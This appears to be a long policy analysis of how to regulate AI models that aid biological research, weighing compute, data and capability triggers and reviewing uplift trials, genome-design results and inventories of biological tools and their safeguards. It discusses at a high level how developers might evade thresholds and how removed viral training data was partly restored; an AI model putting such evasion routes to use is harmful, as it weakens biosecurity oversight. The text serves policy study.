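| Compute spent on biological data | The largest biological models | Small specialised models | The developer, from its computing records | Stay just under the threshold or adapt an existing model |
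| Type of training data | Models of any size that learn from sensitive data | Models that gain a dangerous ability from ordinary data | An expert body classifies the data; the developer declares what it used | Conceal the data or leave the sensitive training to someone else |
| Tested capability | Any model that shows a dangerous ability in a test | Abilities that no test covers, or that appear only when tools work together | The developer or an outside tester with biosecurity expertise | Avoid testing or choose weak tests |

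Compute is the easiest of the three selective triggers to apply, but the wording of a threshold can leave gaps. The executive order's lower threshold applied to models trained "primarily on biological sequence data", so a developer could have avoided it by adding enough data of other kinds. The compute figure would also need regular revision, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warns.

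Training data is more closely connected to what a biological model can do. The developers of ESM3 found that a version trained without certain viral data was worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins than a version trained with it, but performed only slightly worse on other proteins. This supports safeguards triggered by training data, but only for one family of models and one kind of task. Hanke and colleagues note that models generally do worse on tasks further from their training data, but Bloomfield and colleagues cite evidence that some can extend to new kinds of biological design.

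The definition of sensitive data also affects which models the trigger covers. Bloomfield and colleagues limit their criterion to data that are not widely accessible. Hanke and colleagues drop that limit and would rely on Biosecurity Data Levels, a proposed scheme for grading datasets by risk. They treat exclusive data as a reason for a higher risk score, because a model trained on such data is less likely to duplicate an ability that open models already have. Both versions depend heavily on developers' honesty. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked the government to develop tools that could check whether a model's training data included sensitive material.

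Rivera considers capability a better guide to risk than compute, but finds few ways to test it in biological models. Question-and-answer tests for chatbots do not work on a model that produces protein structures, and biological tools are so varied that a general test is hard to design. Pannu and colleagues favour testing with harmless stand-ins to avoid the danger of realistic tests, though a stand-in is useful only if success with it predicts success with what it replaces.

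### When a capability trigger discourages testing

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that developers will avoid looking for dangerous capabilities, a concern that is especially relevant to biology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security expects many developers to be very reluctant to test for them, because a bad result could stigmatise their model and might itself be hazardous information. A small academic group also gains little from spending scarce money on a test that could delay its publication.

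A law that requires tests regardless of the results must still specify which developers have to run them. It could base that on the type of data or the purpose of the model, then use the test results to determine which safeguards apply. Developers could still choose weak tests unless the law set a testing standard or required an outside tester.

Judging a model by its intended purpose is more practical for biological models than for chatbots. Hanke and colleagues point out that developers build many biological models for one specific task, so they know the intended capability before training starts. A chatbot may develop a dangerous ability that no one intended. US policy already asked laboratory scientists to judge in advance whether an experiment could reasonably lead to a result of concern. Judging by purpose works less well for biological foundation models, which are broad models that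 other researchers adapt to many tasks.

Developers' own publicity can also help regulators decide which models to scrutinize. In biology, the ability that makes a model useful is often the one that worries regulators, and developers already run performance tests to show how well their models work. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggests using some of those tests as safety tests. It also considers a developer's claim to have achieved a capability of concern sufficient reason for scrutiny. Academics would find this trigger hard to avoid, because they would have to give up credit for their best results.

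These solutions still leave developers with a reason to keep quiet. Hanke and colleagues propose that the lead scientist on an academic project flag the need for a review, but they admit that some scientists might not do so if it could cost money or endanger future grants. Experts also disagree about what someone can "reasonably anticipate". Hanke and colleagues suggest two independent reviewers for each case and an anonymised register of past decisions. Funding bodies could also check grant applications for risky projects, but many lack the expertise, and companies that pay for their own research do not apply to them.

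### Objections from academic science

Rivera details the burden on academic groups. To let people use a model without downloading it, a laboratory has to pay for servers and build and maintain an interface, usually without extra funds or staff. Academics are also poorly placed to decide which strangers to trust. Rivera concludes that managed access is not the right control for today's biological tools. The usual reply is that governments should pay. Rivera wants the US Department of Energy's national laboratories to be able to host high-risk models, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggests adding money to research grants specifically for safety testing. Without this help, field-specific safeguards could place the greatest burden on the small developers that a spending threshold protects.

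Data that connect a virus's genes to how severe a disease it causes could help someone create a more dangerous virus, but scientists need the same data to develop vaccines and treatments. Restricting access would also favour rich laboratories, which can produce their own data or negotiate special access. Rivera would therefore restrict only sensitive or potentially high-consequence data. A precedent is All of Us, an American health research programme that gives trained and registered users graded access to human genetic data.

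Critics also say that nobody has explained clearly enough how the harm would occur. Rivera finds little agreement on how someone would use a biological tool to cause harm, and argues that without a clear account officials cannot say which tools need controls. At a workshop in January 2025, several protein designers argued that a computer design is harmless until someone makes it, and that finding a design that works takes extensive laboratory screening. Rivera accepts this point about current tools but expects better ones to need less screening, perhaps soon. Bloomfield and colleagues add that checks on DNA orders are essential but cannot stop every attempt to turn a design into a physical agent. The disagreement is partly about how fast designs will become reliable. That uncertainty supports Rivera's recommendation to study the threats before restricting access to existing tools, but it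 is a weaker reason to leave new high-risk projects without any review.

National rules also have limited reach. Bloomfield and colleagues examined 59 publications on biological models and found that 58% had a US author. American authors contributed to 18 of the 20 models that used the most compute, but US law could still miss the most dangerous models if those can be small. Hanke and colleagues warn that slow or inconsistent reviews could drive development to countries with poor oversight and raise the overall risk. Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to align their standards, but would put effective evaluation first even if it meant some differences between countries.

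Scientists may object most strongly to limits on their freedom to publish. When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the model's code, a group of researchers protested in an open letter. They wrote that the journal's reviewers had not had the code either, and that a limit of ten submissions a day kept other scientists from evaluating the model properly. They also expected researchers to waste time recreating it. A biosecurity law that kept models closed could hinder research in similar ways, although no such law caused this dispute. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that attempts to restrict scientific information face acute practical and legal problems.

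The main reply to all these objections is to exempt low-risk tools. Hanke and colleagues say that most biological models so far pose no substantial risk, and they expect their review to apply to only a small fraction of new ones. Developers of the rest could publish as before. Bloomfield and colleagues say that existing US oversight of dual-use research also covers only a tiny fraction of the life sciences. A vaccine group whose work falls inside the sensitive class would still face review, but Hanke and colleagues argue that a review before training is fairer than a demand for new safeguards just before publication, because the group can plan and budget for the review.

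Despite these objections, Rivera also supports mandatory review for a narrow class of computer-based pathogen research, once before funding and again before release. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to restrict access to current tools and whether officials can keep the class narrow. Most of the objections would apply again if the definition were vague or a review took months.

### Why few specialists want equal duties on every model

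Bloomfield and colleagues, Hanke and colleagues, Rivera and Halstead disagree on several points, but none proposes the same duties for every model. An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose developers release 1,000 biological models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and a trigger flags nine of those ten and 5% of the harmless ones. Officials would review about 59 models, which at 20 working days each would take roughly 1,200 days of expert time. Reviewing every model would take 20,000 days and find at most one more dangerous model, or fewer if the extra work made reviewers less careful. Hanke and colleagues point out that few people know enough about AI, biosecurity and national security to do this work, so reviewers' time is scarce. A rule for all AI would add translation apps and many other products unrelated to biology to their workload.

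The best argument for equal duties is that a rule covering every model does not depend on officials guessing correctly where danger will appear, as every selective trigger does. A foundation model may have abilities its developers did not expect. A general-purpose model with no special biological training may learn to run laboratory equipment, and several tools that look harmless alone may be dangerous together. Halstead also expects the number of organisations able to build biological tools to grow rapidly as computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, although he does not conclude that all of them need the same duties.

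This argument better supports a light duty for everyone than a heavy one. Even a selective law requires each developer to find out whether it is covered, and Hanke and colleagues suggest a free "quick scan" tool that developers could use for a first assessment of their models. A government could ask every developer of biological models for a short declaration of each model's purpose and training data, which would cost little. A full evaluation of each model would cost far more and could still miss the danger from combinations.

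## Experiments on general-purpose and biological models

Each possible trigger depends on an assumption about which models bring people closer to causing biological harm, and experiments can test part of that assumption. For general-purpose models, most experiments measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. The results of two studies from February 2026 seem to conflict, because novices gained little from AI models in a laboratory but a great deal at a computer. For biological models, the evidence comes mostly from expert teams demonstrating what a model can design.

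### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI tools, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests.

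The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had safety training and a short introduction to language models, but no teaching in biology. Their five tasks together simulated the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, completion of the three core tasks, before the trial began. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

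Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The models did seem to help with parts of the work. Participants who had them did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those with only the internet, though even that gap narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier, and on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked, more of them completed the step.

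Because these numbers were small, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimate that access to language models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so language models may have slightly lowered novices' success rate, made no difference or more than doubled it, but a very large effect is unlikely.

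The trial was also less sensitive than its designers had intended. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to complete the core sequence. Outside experts and experienced forecasters guessed 12% and 27%, also far too high. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing. The result for the core sequence is therefore weak evidence that models do not help. The upper end of the estimate for a typical task is more useful to lawmakers, because it suggests a limit on how much the models of that time helped novices.

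The effect of a given uplift on public safety is harder to estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The 2025 estimate is well below fivefold even at its upper end. But the forecast concerns an event with very few precedents, and the survey's participants had overestimated how many novices would succeed.

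### Larger gains at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* studied two groups of novices. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions over two months, alternating between working with and without language models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each typically did one longer task, either with models or without. The tasks came from eight sets of biology tests, and participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved ones.

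With models, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's figure of 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was roughly three and a half times as high. The laboratory estimate of 1.4 is a ratio of success rates, so comparing it directly with 4.16 would exaggerate the contrast. The contrast is still large, and even the low end of this study's interval is well above 1, which would mean no effect.

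Novices with models did better than experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. The comparison may favour the novices, because they had ample time while the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, so more skilful users might have gained more.

The novices gained nothing from models on one long virology task, scoring 0.534 with them and 0.582 without. Both groups had received the scientific paper that the task was based on, and the researchers suspect that this left them with little to search for. If so, much of a model's value to a novice may come from finding the right source. The evidence for this is weak because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests.

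The study has other weaknesses. Participants knew when they had access to AI, which may have affected their effort, and a few found some of the test questions published online. The results on most of the written tests depend on only ten people. Still, the advantage appeared on seven of the eight sets, so it is hard to attribute to one badly designed test.

### Why the two results differ

Written tests give a model a clear question, usually from an expert. A novice at the laboratory bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what matters and put it into words. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices also may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. An expert can do both, so high scores on expert questions may be a poor measure of how much a beginner will benefit.

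Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less confident in them, while those without became more convinced that AI would have helped. Many participants with models made limited use of them, and 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But people who used the models more were no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

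Bad advice was another cause. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a new analysis of the trial's chat records and laboratory notebooks by SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations. One task included choices that participants could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen correctly, but the notebooks show that only 29 had made choices that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 completed the task, a success rate of 41% rather than the 21% implied by the original count, so a lack of practical skill explained fewer of the failures than that count had suggested.

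Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. Their recount covers only one task, and the people who chose well may also have been more careful in the lab, so it cannot prove that better advice would have helped the others succeed. But it weakens the common interpretation of the trial, that a lack of practical skill explains nearly all of the failure.

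The two explanations favour different policies. If the obstacle was a lack of practical skill, it would remain however good the models became. That would give lawmakers time and make checks on materials and laboratories especially valuable. If the obstacle was poor advice, each new generation of general-purpose models could reduce it further, which would strengthen the case for examining the companies that build the leading models.

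Other scientists at SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on attackers lacking them. The trial partly supports this view. More than half of the participants with only the internet grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But more than nine in ten participants in both groups failed to complete the core sequence, even with equipment and supplies at hand. Some individual skills may be easier to acquire than specialists thought, but a long series of steps remains hard to complete.

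### Newer trials and better tests

Participants in the laboratory trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and could use GPT-5 only in the trial's last weeks. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models. As of mid-November 2026, nobody appears to have published a completed laboratory trial that used them.

Such trials are slow to organise. Luca Righetti, one of the laboratory trial's two senior authors, reports in a post for METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, that setting up and running the trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out during the trial itself. Righetti thinks that skilled staff are scarcer than money, and proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers can run before each release. He adds that this works only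 when a developer can correct a mistake after release, so it would not work for open-weight models.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial, published in November 2026. The developer, Reflection, gave novices five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Each participant used either Reflection's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3, and nobody carried out any laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial's design does not support so firm a conclusion. There were few participants, one extreme result distorted the scores, and the trial compared the two models with each other, whereas measuring uplift requires a comparison with the internet alone. Reflection says that laboratory trials for its more capable models are at an early stage.

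Tests of the models themselves are quicker, but *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in existing tests no longer reveal much about what new models can do. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that specialists think are relevant to real risks. A developer that reports only an overall score could therefore hide the most important change.

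Newer tests are designed to be closer to ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI says it used raw data because everyday work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, while older tests use charts and pictures that scientists selected for publication. This addresses one cause of the disagreement between the February studies. However, the test measures only the model's performance, so it doesn't show what a beginner could do with the model's answers.

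Governments may eventually run more of this research. In late 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab has £100 million in government funding and commitments of up to £200 million more from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the lab tests models, it will have to show that it can report unwelcome results about the companies that help fund it.

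### Working genomes designed with biological models

In 2025, researchers from Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. In laboratory tests, 16 of the designs produced viruses that infected and killed *E. coli*. Hindustan Times describes this as the first time generative AI had helped compose a complete, functional genome. Earlier biological models had produced working proteins and small sets of genes.

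To judge how far this is from a danger to people, it helps to separate several achievements that news reports tend to merge. Chan and colleagues list them in rough order of difficulty:

- predicting what a protein or gene does;
- improving an existing sequence;
- designing a working protein;
- writing a gene, or a whole genome;
- turning that genome into a living organism or working virus;
- producing one with hazardous properties.

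The bacteriophage work reached the fifth of these achievements for one small, well-known type of virus that does not infect people. The researchers started from a natural bacteriophage. Later work that Chan and colleagues cite found that Evo 2 produces working designs only within a narrow range of known relatives, and other studies found that its sequences lack some of the large-scale organisation of natural genomes. Chan and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from these limits, because a design need not be very new to raise safety concerns. They also point out that a new virus would need several further properties to be dangerous to people.

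This result is more relevant to worse harm than to wider access. It shows that biological models can help design whole working viruses, but the users were experts with a laboratory, so it does not show what a beginner could do. The work was done at a university and a research institute, which a spending trigger would almost certainly leave out. A field-specific safeguard could cover their models, although lawmakers would still have to decide whether work on bacteriophages, which may have medical uses, belongs in the sensitive class.

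### Models trained without viral data

The developers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans, and the model is weaker at tasks that involve those viruses. ESM3 also became weaker at virus-related tasks when its developers withheld viral data. This is evidence that the danger of a biological model does not come mainly from its size, since removing a small part of the data made a large difference to one kind of ability.

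Chan and colleagues report that this removal has not proved durable, because other researchers have partly recovered the missing abilities in both models. Exclusion may still delay misuse or make it harder. But a law that treated it as sufficient would rely on a safeguard that has already failed in tests, which is one reason for interest in also restricting access to the most sensitive pathogen data.

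### When an agent operates biological tools

The studies above test general-purpose and biological models separately, but people increasingly use them together. An AI agent is a system that can plan a task, operate other software and carry out many steps without asking its user each time. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum warned that an agent and a biological tool may together have capabilities that testers miss when they examine either one alone.

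Experts who test a biological tool by itself may rate its risk as low because few people have the skills to use it. A language model tested by itself may also look safe, because it cannot design a protein well. An agent that can operate the tool may remove both limits, even if neither the agent nor the tool has improved.

Experts could benefit too. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that agents can already carry out some design work from start to finish, which lets an expert try far more designs than before. Chan and colleagues report one example with a peaceful purpose, in which Claude, working on its own, designed new proteins that attach to chosen targets, and laboratory tests confirmed that they worked. So a general-purpose model can now do some of the design work associated with specialised models.

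Supporters of a developer-based rule see this as a reason to regulate the companies with the best agents. A company that hosts an agent can see which tools it uses, require human approval for risky steps and stop suspicious work. The small university group that wrote the tool can do none of this after publishing it. The Forum also warns that agents may learn to imitate some functions of restricted tools using published research. If they can, limiting access to the tools will offer less protection, and the agent will be a better place to apply controls.

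Supporters of biology-specific safeguards can cite the same document. The Forum says that frontier developers cannot monitor all the biological tools in use, and that no single organisation can manage the combined risk. It also recommends checks outside the model, including screening DNA orders. Frontier developers also cannot see how a tool is used when an expert works without an agent, or when the agent is an open-weight model on the user's own computer.

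Researchers could test part of this disagreement by giving the same harmless design task and the same biological tools to a leading commercial agent and to a freely downloadable one. A large and lasting gap in performance would support focusing on a few companies, while a small one would favour safeguards on tools and materials. The Forum's brief does not settle the question, because it rests largely on consultation with experts, many from the Forum's member companies, which have an interest in presenting responsibility as shared.

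Automated laboratories could let agents run experiments as well as produce designs. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) describes a project in which OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, had ChatGPT plan how to produce a protein while robots ran the experiments. The system completed more than 30,000 experiments in six months and, by the companies' account, cut production costs by 40%. Independent scientists have not yet reviewed the results, and Ginkgo's founders say people still have to supply the right questions and limits.

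The biologist Stephen Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (November 2026) discusses a similar laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments with DNA. Turner expects such systems to reduce the skill their users need. But he points out that people built and stocked the laboratory and repaired its equipment, and that the published work does not show that novices could use it for anything dangerous. If laboratories like these replace practical skill, novices' lack of it will protect the public less. The laboratories would then be an obvious place for a safeguard specific to biology, because their owners can check who is asking for an experiment and why.

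### The 2024 critique, two years on

Much of this research responds to calls for better evidence. Much of the early concern came from a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which chatbots readily gave students worrying information about biological threats. Later controlled studies found little or no benefit from using language models. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, too small to distinguish from chance. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without language models.

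At the end of 2024, Peppin and colleagues concluded in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that popular concerns about AI and biological risk were "not supported by the available scientific evidence". They saw uncertainty both in the theories of how AI would add to the risk and in the experiments meant to test them, and called for more rigorous work.

Later studies partly address the complaint about experiments. The 2025 laboratory trial tested practical work, with random assignment, a control group, blind judging and a preregistered plan. Hong and colleagues say that earlier laboratory studies were rare and had ten participants or fewer. The computer study let people use several models over many hours, which is closer to real use than a single question and answer. Both studies are still limited by small numbers. The trial had too few successes to answer its main question, and the computer study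 relied on ten participants for most of its own written tests, although it criticises earlier work for having as few as eight to ten.

Researchers have answered the complaint about theory less fully. They now describe in more detail how AI might help at particular stages, but Rivera found in 2025 that specialists did not agree on how anyone would use a biological tool to cause harm, and that disagreement remains. No published experiment follows the whole path from intention to usable result.

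The 2024 conclusion is now out of date for work at a computer, where there is strong evidence of uplift. It holds up better for laboratory work, though for a different reason. There was hardly any evidence in 2024, and the one careful trial since then is inconclusive, because its results are consistent with the model being either useless or fairly helpful. Peppin and colleagues also advised paying more attention to biological tools, and the bacteriophage result has strengthened the case for doing so.

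### Volunteers and real attackers

Even a perfect trial would study volunteers, whose circumstances differ from an attacker's. Some of these differences would bias the results upward and others downward, so no single adjustment can correct for them.

| Condition | Volunteers in the laboratory trial | Someone planning an attack | Likely effect on the trial's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and supplies | A fully stocked laboratory | Would have to obtain both without attracting attention | Overstates success |
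| Form of the work | Separate tasks, some of them simplified, with staff to check the results | One continuous project with no outside checks | Overstates success |
| Safety filters | Switched off | Would meet them on some models | Overstates the help available |
| Time | Eight weeks, with no work outside the sessions | Could continue for months or years | Understates success |
| Help from other people | None | Could recruit or pay someone with experience | Understates success |
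| Skill with AI | A four-hour introduction | Could practise, or use better tools as they appear | Understates the help available |

Safety filters may matter less than the table suggests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. But some of them may have had a request refused without mentioning it, and the models dated from 2025.

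Trials also measure average performance, but the danger comes from a very small number of people. In a hypothetical trial where none of 77 participants completed the core sequence, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%, or one person in 26. A trial of this size cannot detect the rare individual who is unusually able or persistent, who would be most likely to succeed in a real attempt. Measuring a success rate of one in a thousand would require thousands of participants.

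The participants were also not the most worrying kind of user. Righetti, in his post for METR, says that the trial directly addressed only one scenario, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't do. A team of experts working on something new would be much harder to study, because experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when nobody has done the work before, and the research itself would need close supervision. He wants pilot studies to begin now. Until they produce results, a small measured uplift for novices is weak evidence of how much AI would help trained scientists.

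The researchers also chose the volunteers' tasks, picking ones that would show differences between the groups. Volunteers who got stuck could only try again or move on to another task. Someone who wanted to cause harm could instead switch to an easier plan or give up. AI might influence that decision, but these trials don't test whether it does.

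## Surveys of who builds the models and which have safeguards

Experiments measure what people can do with a particular model, but not how many models have dangerous capabilities or who controls them. Rules for large developers rest on the assumption that a few large firms control these models. Researchers have compiled inventories of biological models that partly test this assumption. For general-purpose models, the closest evidence is an estimate of how far downloadable models lag behind the leading closed ones.

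### The Global Risk Index

In September 2025 Webster and colleagues released the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, the most detailed public attempt to grade such tools by danger. It was a joint project of RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where Moulange works. The team looked for eight kinds of tool, from protein engineering to automated experiments, by searching the scientific literature, asking experts for suggestions and running some targeted searches. They found 1,131 tools according to Zakaria (2026), *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for RAND Europe, or 1,107 according to Chan and colleagues. The team shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier of their field and assessed 57 of those, chosen for variety in their tasks, designs and potential for misuse.

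The team scored each of the 57 tools on the capabilities that could aid misuse and on how mature and available it was, then combined the scores. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 tools (23%) fell in the highest class, "Red", which indicates high concern. Another 15 (26%) were "Amber", which calls for case-by-case review, and the other 29 needed no immediate action. According to Chan and colleagues, 61.5% of the tools in the highest class (eight of 13) were fully open source, though one tool more or less would change that share by almost eight percentage points.

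This result is partly circular because the combined score counts availability, so an open tool is more likely to end up in the highest class than an equally capable closed one. A better test is whether developers restrict the more dangerous tools more often. Chan and colleagues report no correlation between capabilities relevant to misuse and accessibility. With only 57 tools, they could easily have missed a weak correlation, but a strong one would probably have shown up. Its absence suggests that developers were not reliably restricting their most dangerous tools.

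The 23% is also a poor estimate for biological tools in general, because the team picked the 57 from the frontier. The share among the other thousand or so is probably much lower.

Webster and colleagues did not name the 57 tools. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper from a weekend hackathon, take this to be a deliberate choice to avoid helping anyone misuse the tools. It is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from checking individual scores or looking up who built the 13 tools of most concern. According to the published figures, the 57 tools came from 24 countries, which is evidence against the idea that a few firms in one country hold the frontier.

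The grades will also go out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore building an observatory that will use automated searches to find new tools and experts to assess them. It will publish summaries and share the detailed assessments with trusted governments. An agency enforcing a capability trigger would need something similar.

### How many models have safeguards

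*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (February 2026) is the largest count of safeguards. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, commissioned it from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The count covers 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. The researchers started from about 34,000 papers and used language models to select the relevant ones and extract the details. People reviewed the 72 most notable models in full and checked every entry that reported a safeguard. The count should therefore contain few false claims of safeguards, but the language models may have missed some real ones.

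Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguard. The average hides a very sharp division:

| Group | Share with a documented safeguard | Most common safeguards, among models that have any |
|---|---|---|
| Leading language models | 95% | Filters on requests and answers (95%), limits on access (62%) |
| All other models | 1.4%, or about 17 models | Safety measures added after training (65%), removal of dangerous training data (35%) |

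Risk assessments before release were also rare, at 2.5% of all models, and 60% of those were leading language models. An earlier Epoch AI survey, described in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), found safeguards on fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models. The most capable ones, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards. Both surveys come from the same institute, so neither independently confirms the other.

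Most biological models probably pose too little risk to need a safeguard, so 1.4% is a poor measure of negligence. Lawmakers need to know what share of the dangerous models lack safeguards. Outsiders cannot work this out by matching the two inventories, because Webster and colleagues withheld the names of the tools they listed and Epoch AI removed the details of safeguards from its public database. Epoch AI will share those details with people who have a legitimate interest, so a government could probably get both lists and compare them, at very little cost next to a new law.

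The 1.4% figure may also be too generous, because Epoch AI counted safeguards without judging whether they work. Only 6% of the biological models with safeguards filter requests or answers. Many of the rest rely on measures like data removal, which other researchers have partly reversed in Evo 2 and ESM3.

### Universities, companies and compute

Universities produce the vast majority of the models in Epoch AI's database, followed by research institutes and then companies. The United States and China together account for most of the models, with smaller shares from the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. International collaborations produced 29% of the models with known developers. Developer information was available for only about 72% of the models, so these are broad patterns.

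Companies are far more prominent among the 72 notable models, but this is weaker support for a developer-based rule than it may seem. The notable group includes the leading language models, nearly all of which come from large companies, so some of the difference was to be expected. Some developers of biological models are also not large companies. EvolutionaryScale, which built ESM3, was a start-up, and Evo 2 came from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation.

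The range of training compute is enormous. Epoch AI had figures for only a small subset of models, and these run from 10^17 operations, about a day's work for one graphics processor, to 10^24. ESM3 is at the top of that range, at roughly 10^24 operations, according to Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, who conclude that EU law does not meaningfully regulate it. It makes a useful reference point for the thresholds that lawmakers have considered:

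| Model or threshold | Operations | Relative to ESM3 |
|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion | 2 × 10^20 | About 1/5,000 |
| Threshold for biological models in the 2023 US executive order | 10^23 | 1/10 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 1.4 × 10^23 | About 1/7 |
| ESM3 | About 10^24 | 1 |
| Compute criterion in Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | 10 times |
| Common threshold for a frontier model | 10^26 | 100 times |

So one of the largest biological models would need ten times as much compute to meet Anthropic's criterion, and its developer would also have to meet the revenue or spending test. Epoch AI estimates that a training run of 10^24 operations costs in the high millions of dollars, around 1% of a $1 billion spending threshold. Lowering a general compute threshold to 10^24 would cover ESM3 and few other biological models, but also a great many ordinary language models.

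Epoch AI also thinks the availability and quality of data limit biological models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for the capabilities that could aid misuse. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it fits the slowdown that Villalobos and Atanasov found in the growth of biological training runs after 2021. This view also favours a trigger based on training data over one based on compute.

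A count of developers does not show how many models share a common base. About one in five models in the database (253 of 1,196) adapts an existing model, and 58 of those adapt ESM-2, a family of protein models built by Meta. A spending trigger would probably cover Meta today. A duty on the developers of such widely used base models could therefore influence many smaller projects without regulating each one. It would not affect ESM-2 itself, which anyone can already download.

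About 58% of the models come with the code needed to run them and 46% with their training data, but only 23% have published weights. Just 3.8% are available solely through an interface that the developer controls. The share with published weights understates how many models are effectively available, because someone with the right skills can often rebuild a model if its code and data are public and training is cheap.

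### The move to private data and commercial products

The inventories describe a field that is mostly academic and open, though this may be changing at the leading edge. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has begun to publish a review of AI and biology every six months. The first, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, drew on 21 experts. The second, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), published in May 2026, reports that a shortage of data is holding biological models back and that private datasets are becoming an important way to improve them. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, credits private data and methods for large gains in its newest design system, and gives outsiders no access to the system. Boltz, whose open protein model is widely used, has agreed to train models on data from Pfizer.

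Large AI companies are also moving into biology. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology and drug discovery, to approved organisations such as Amgen and Moderna. Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a drug-discovery start-up. The Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a research organisation, acquired EvolutionaryScale, the developer of ESM3, which is now harder to classify as a start-up.

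If this continues, a developer-based rule would suit biology better than it does now. Advanced models would come from fewer, richer organisations that officials can find and that can afford evaluations. These organisations also tend to keep their models on their own computers, so they could monitor users and withdraw access. GPT-Rosalind is the clearest example, since any rule for frontier developers would already apply to its developer, OpenAI.

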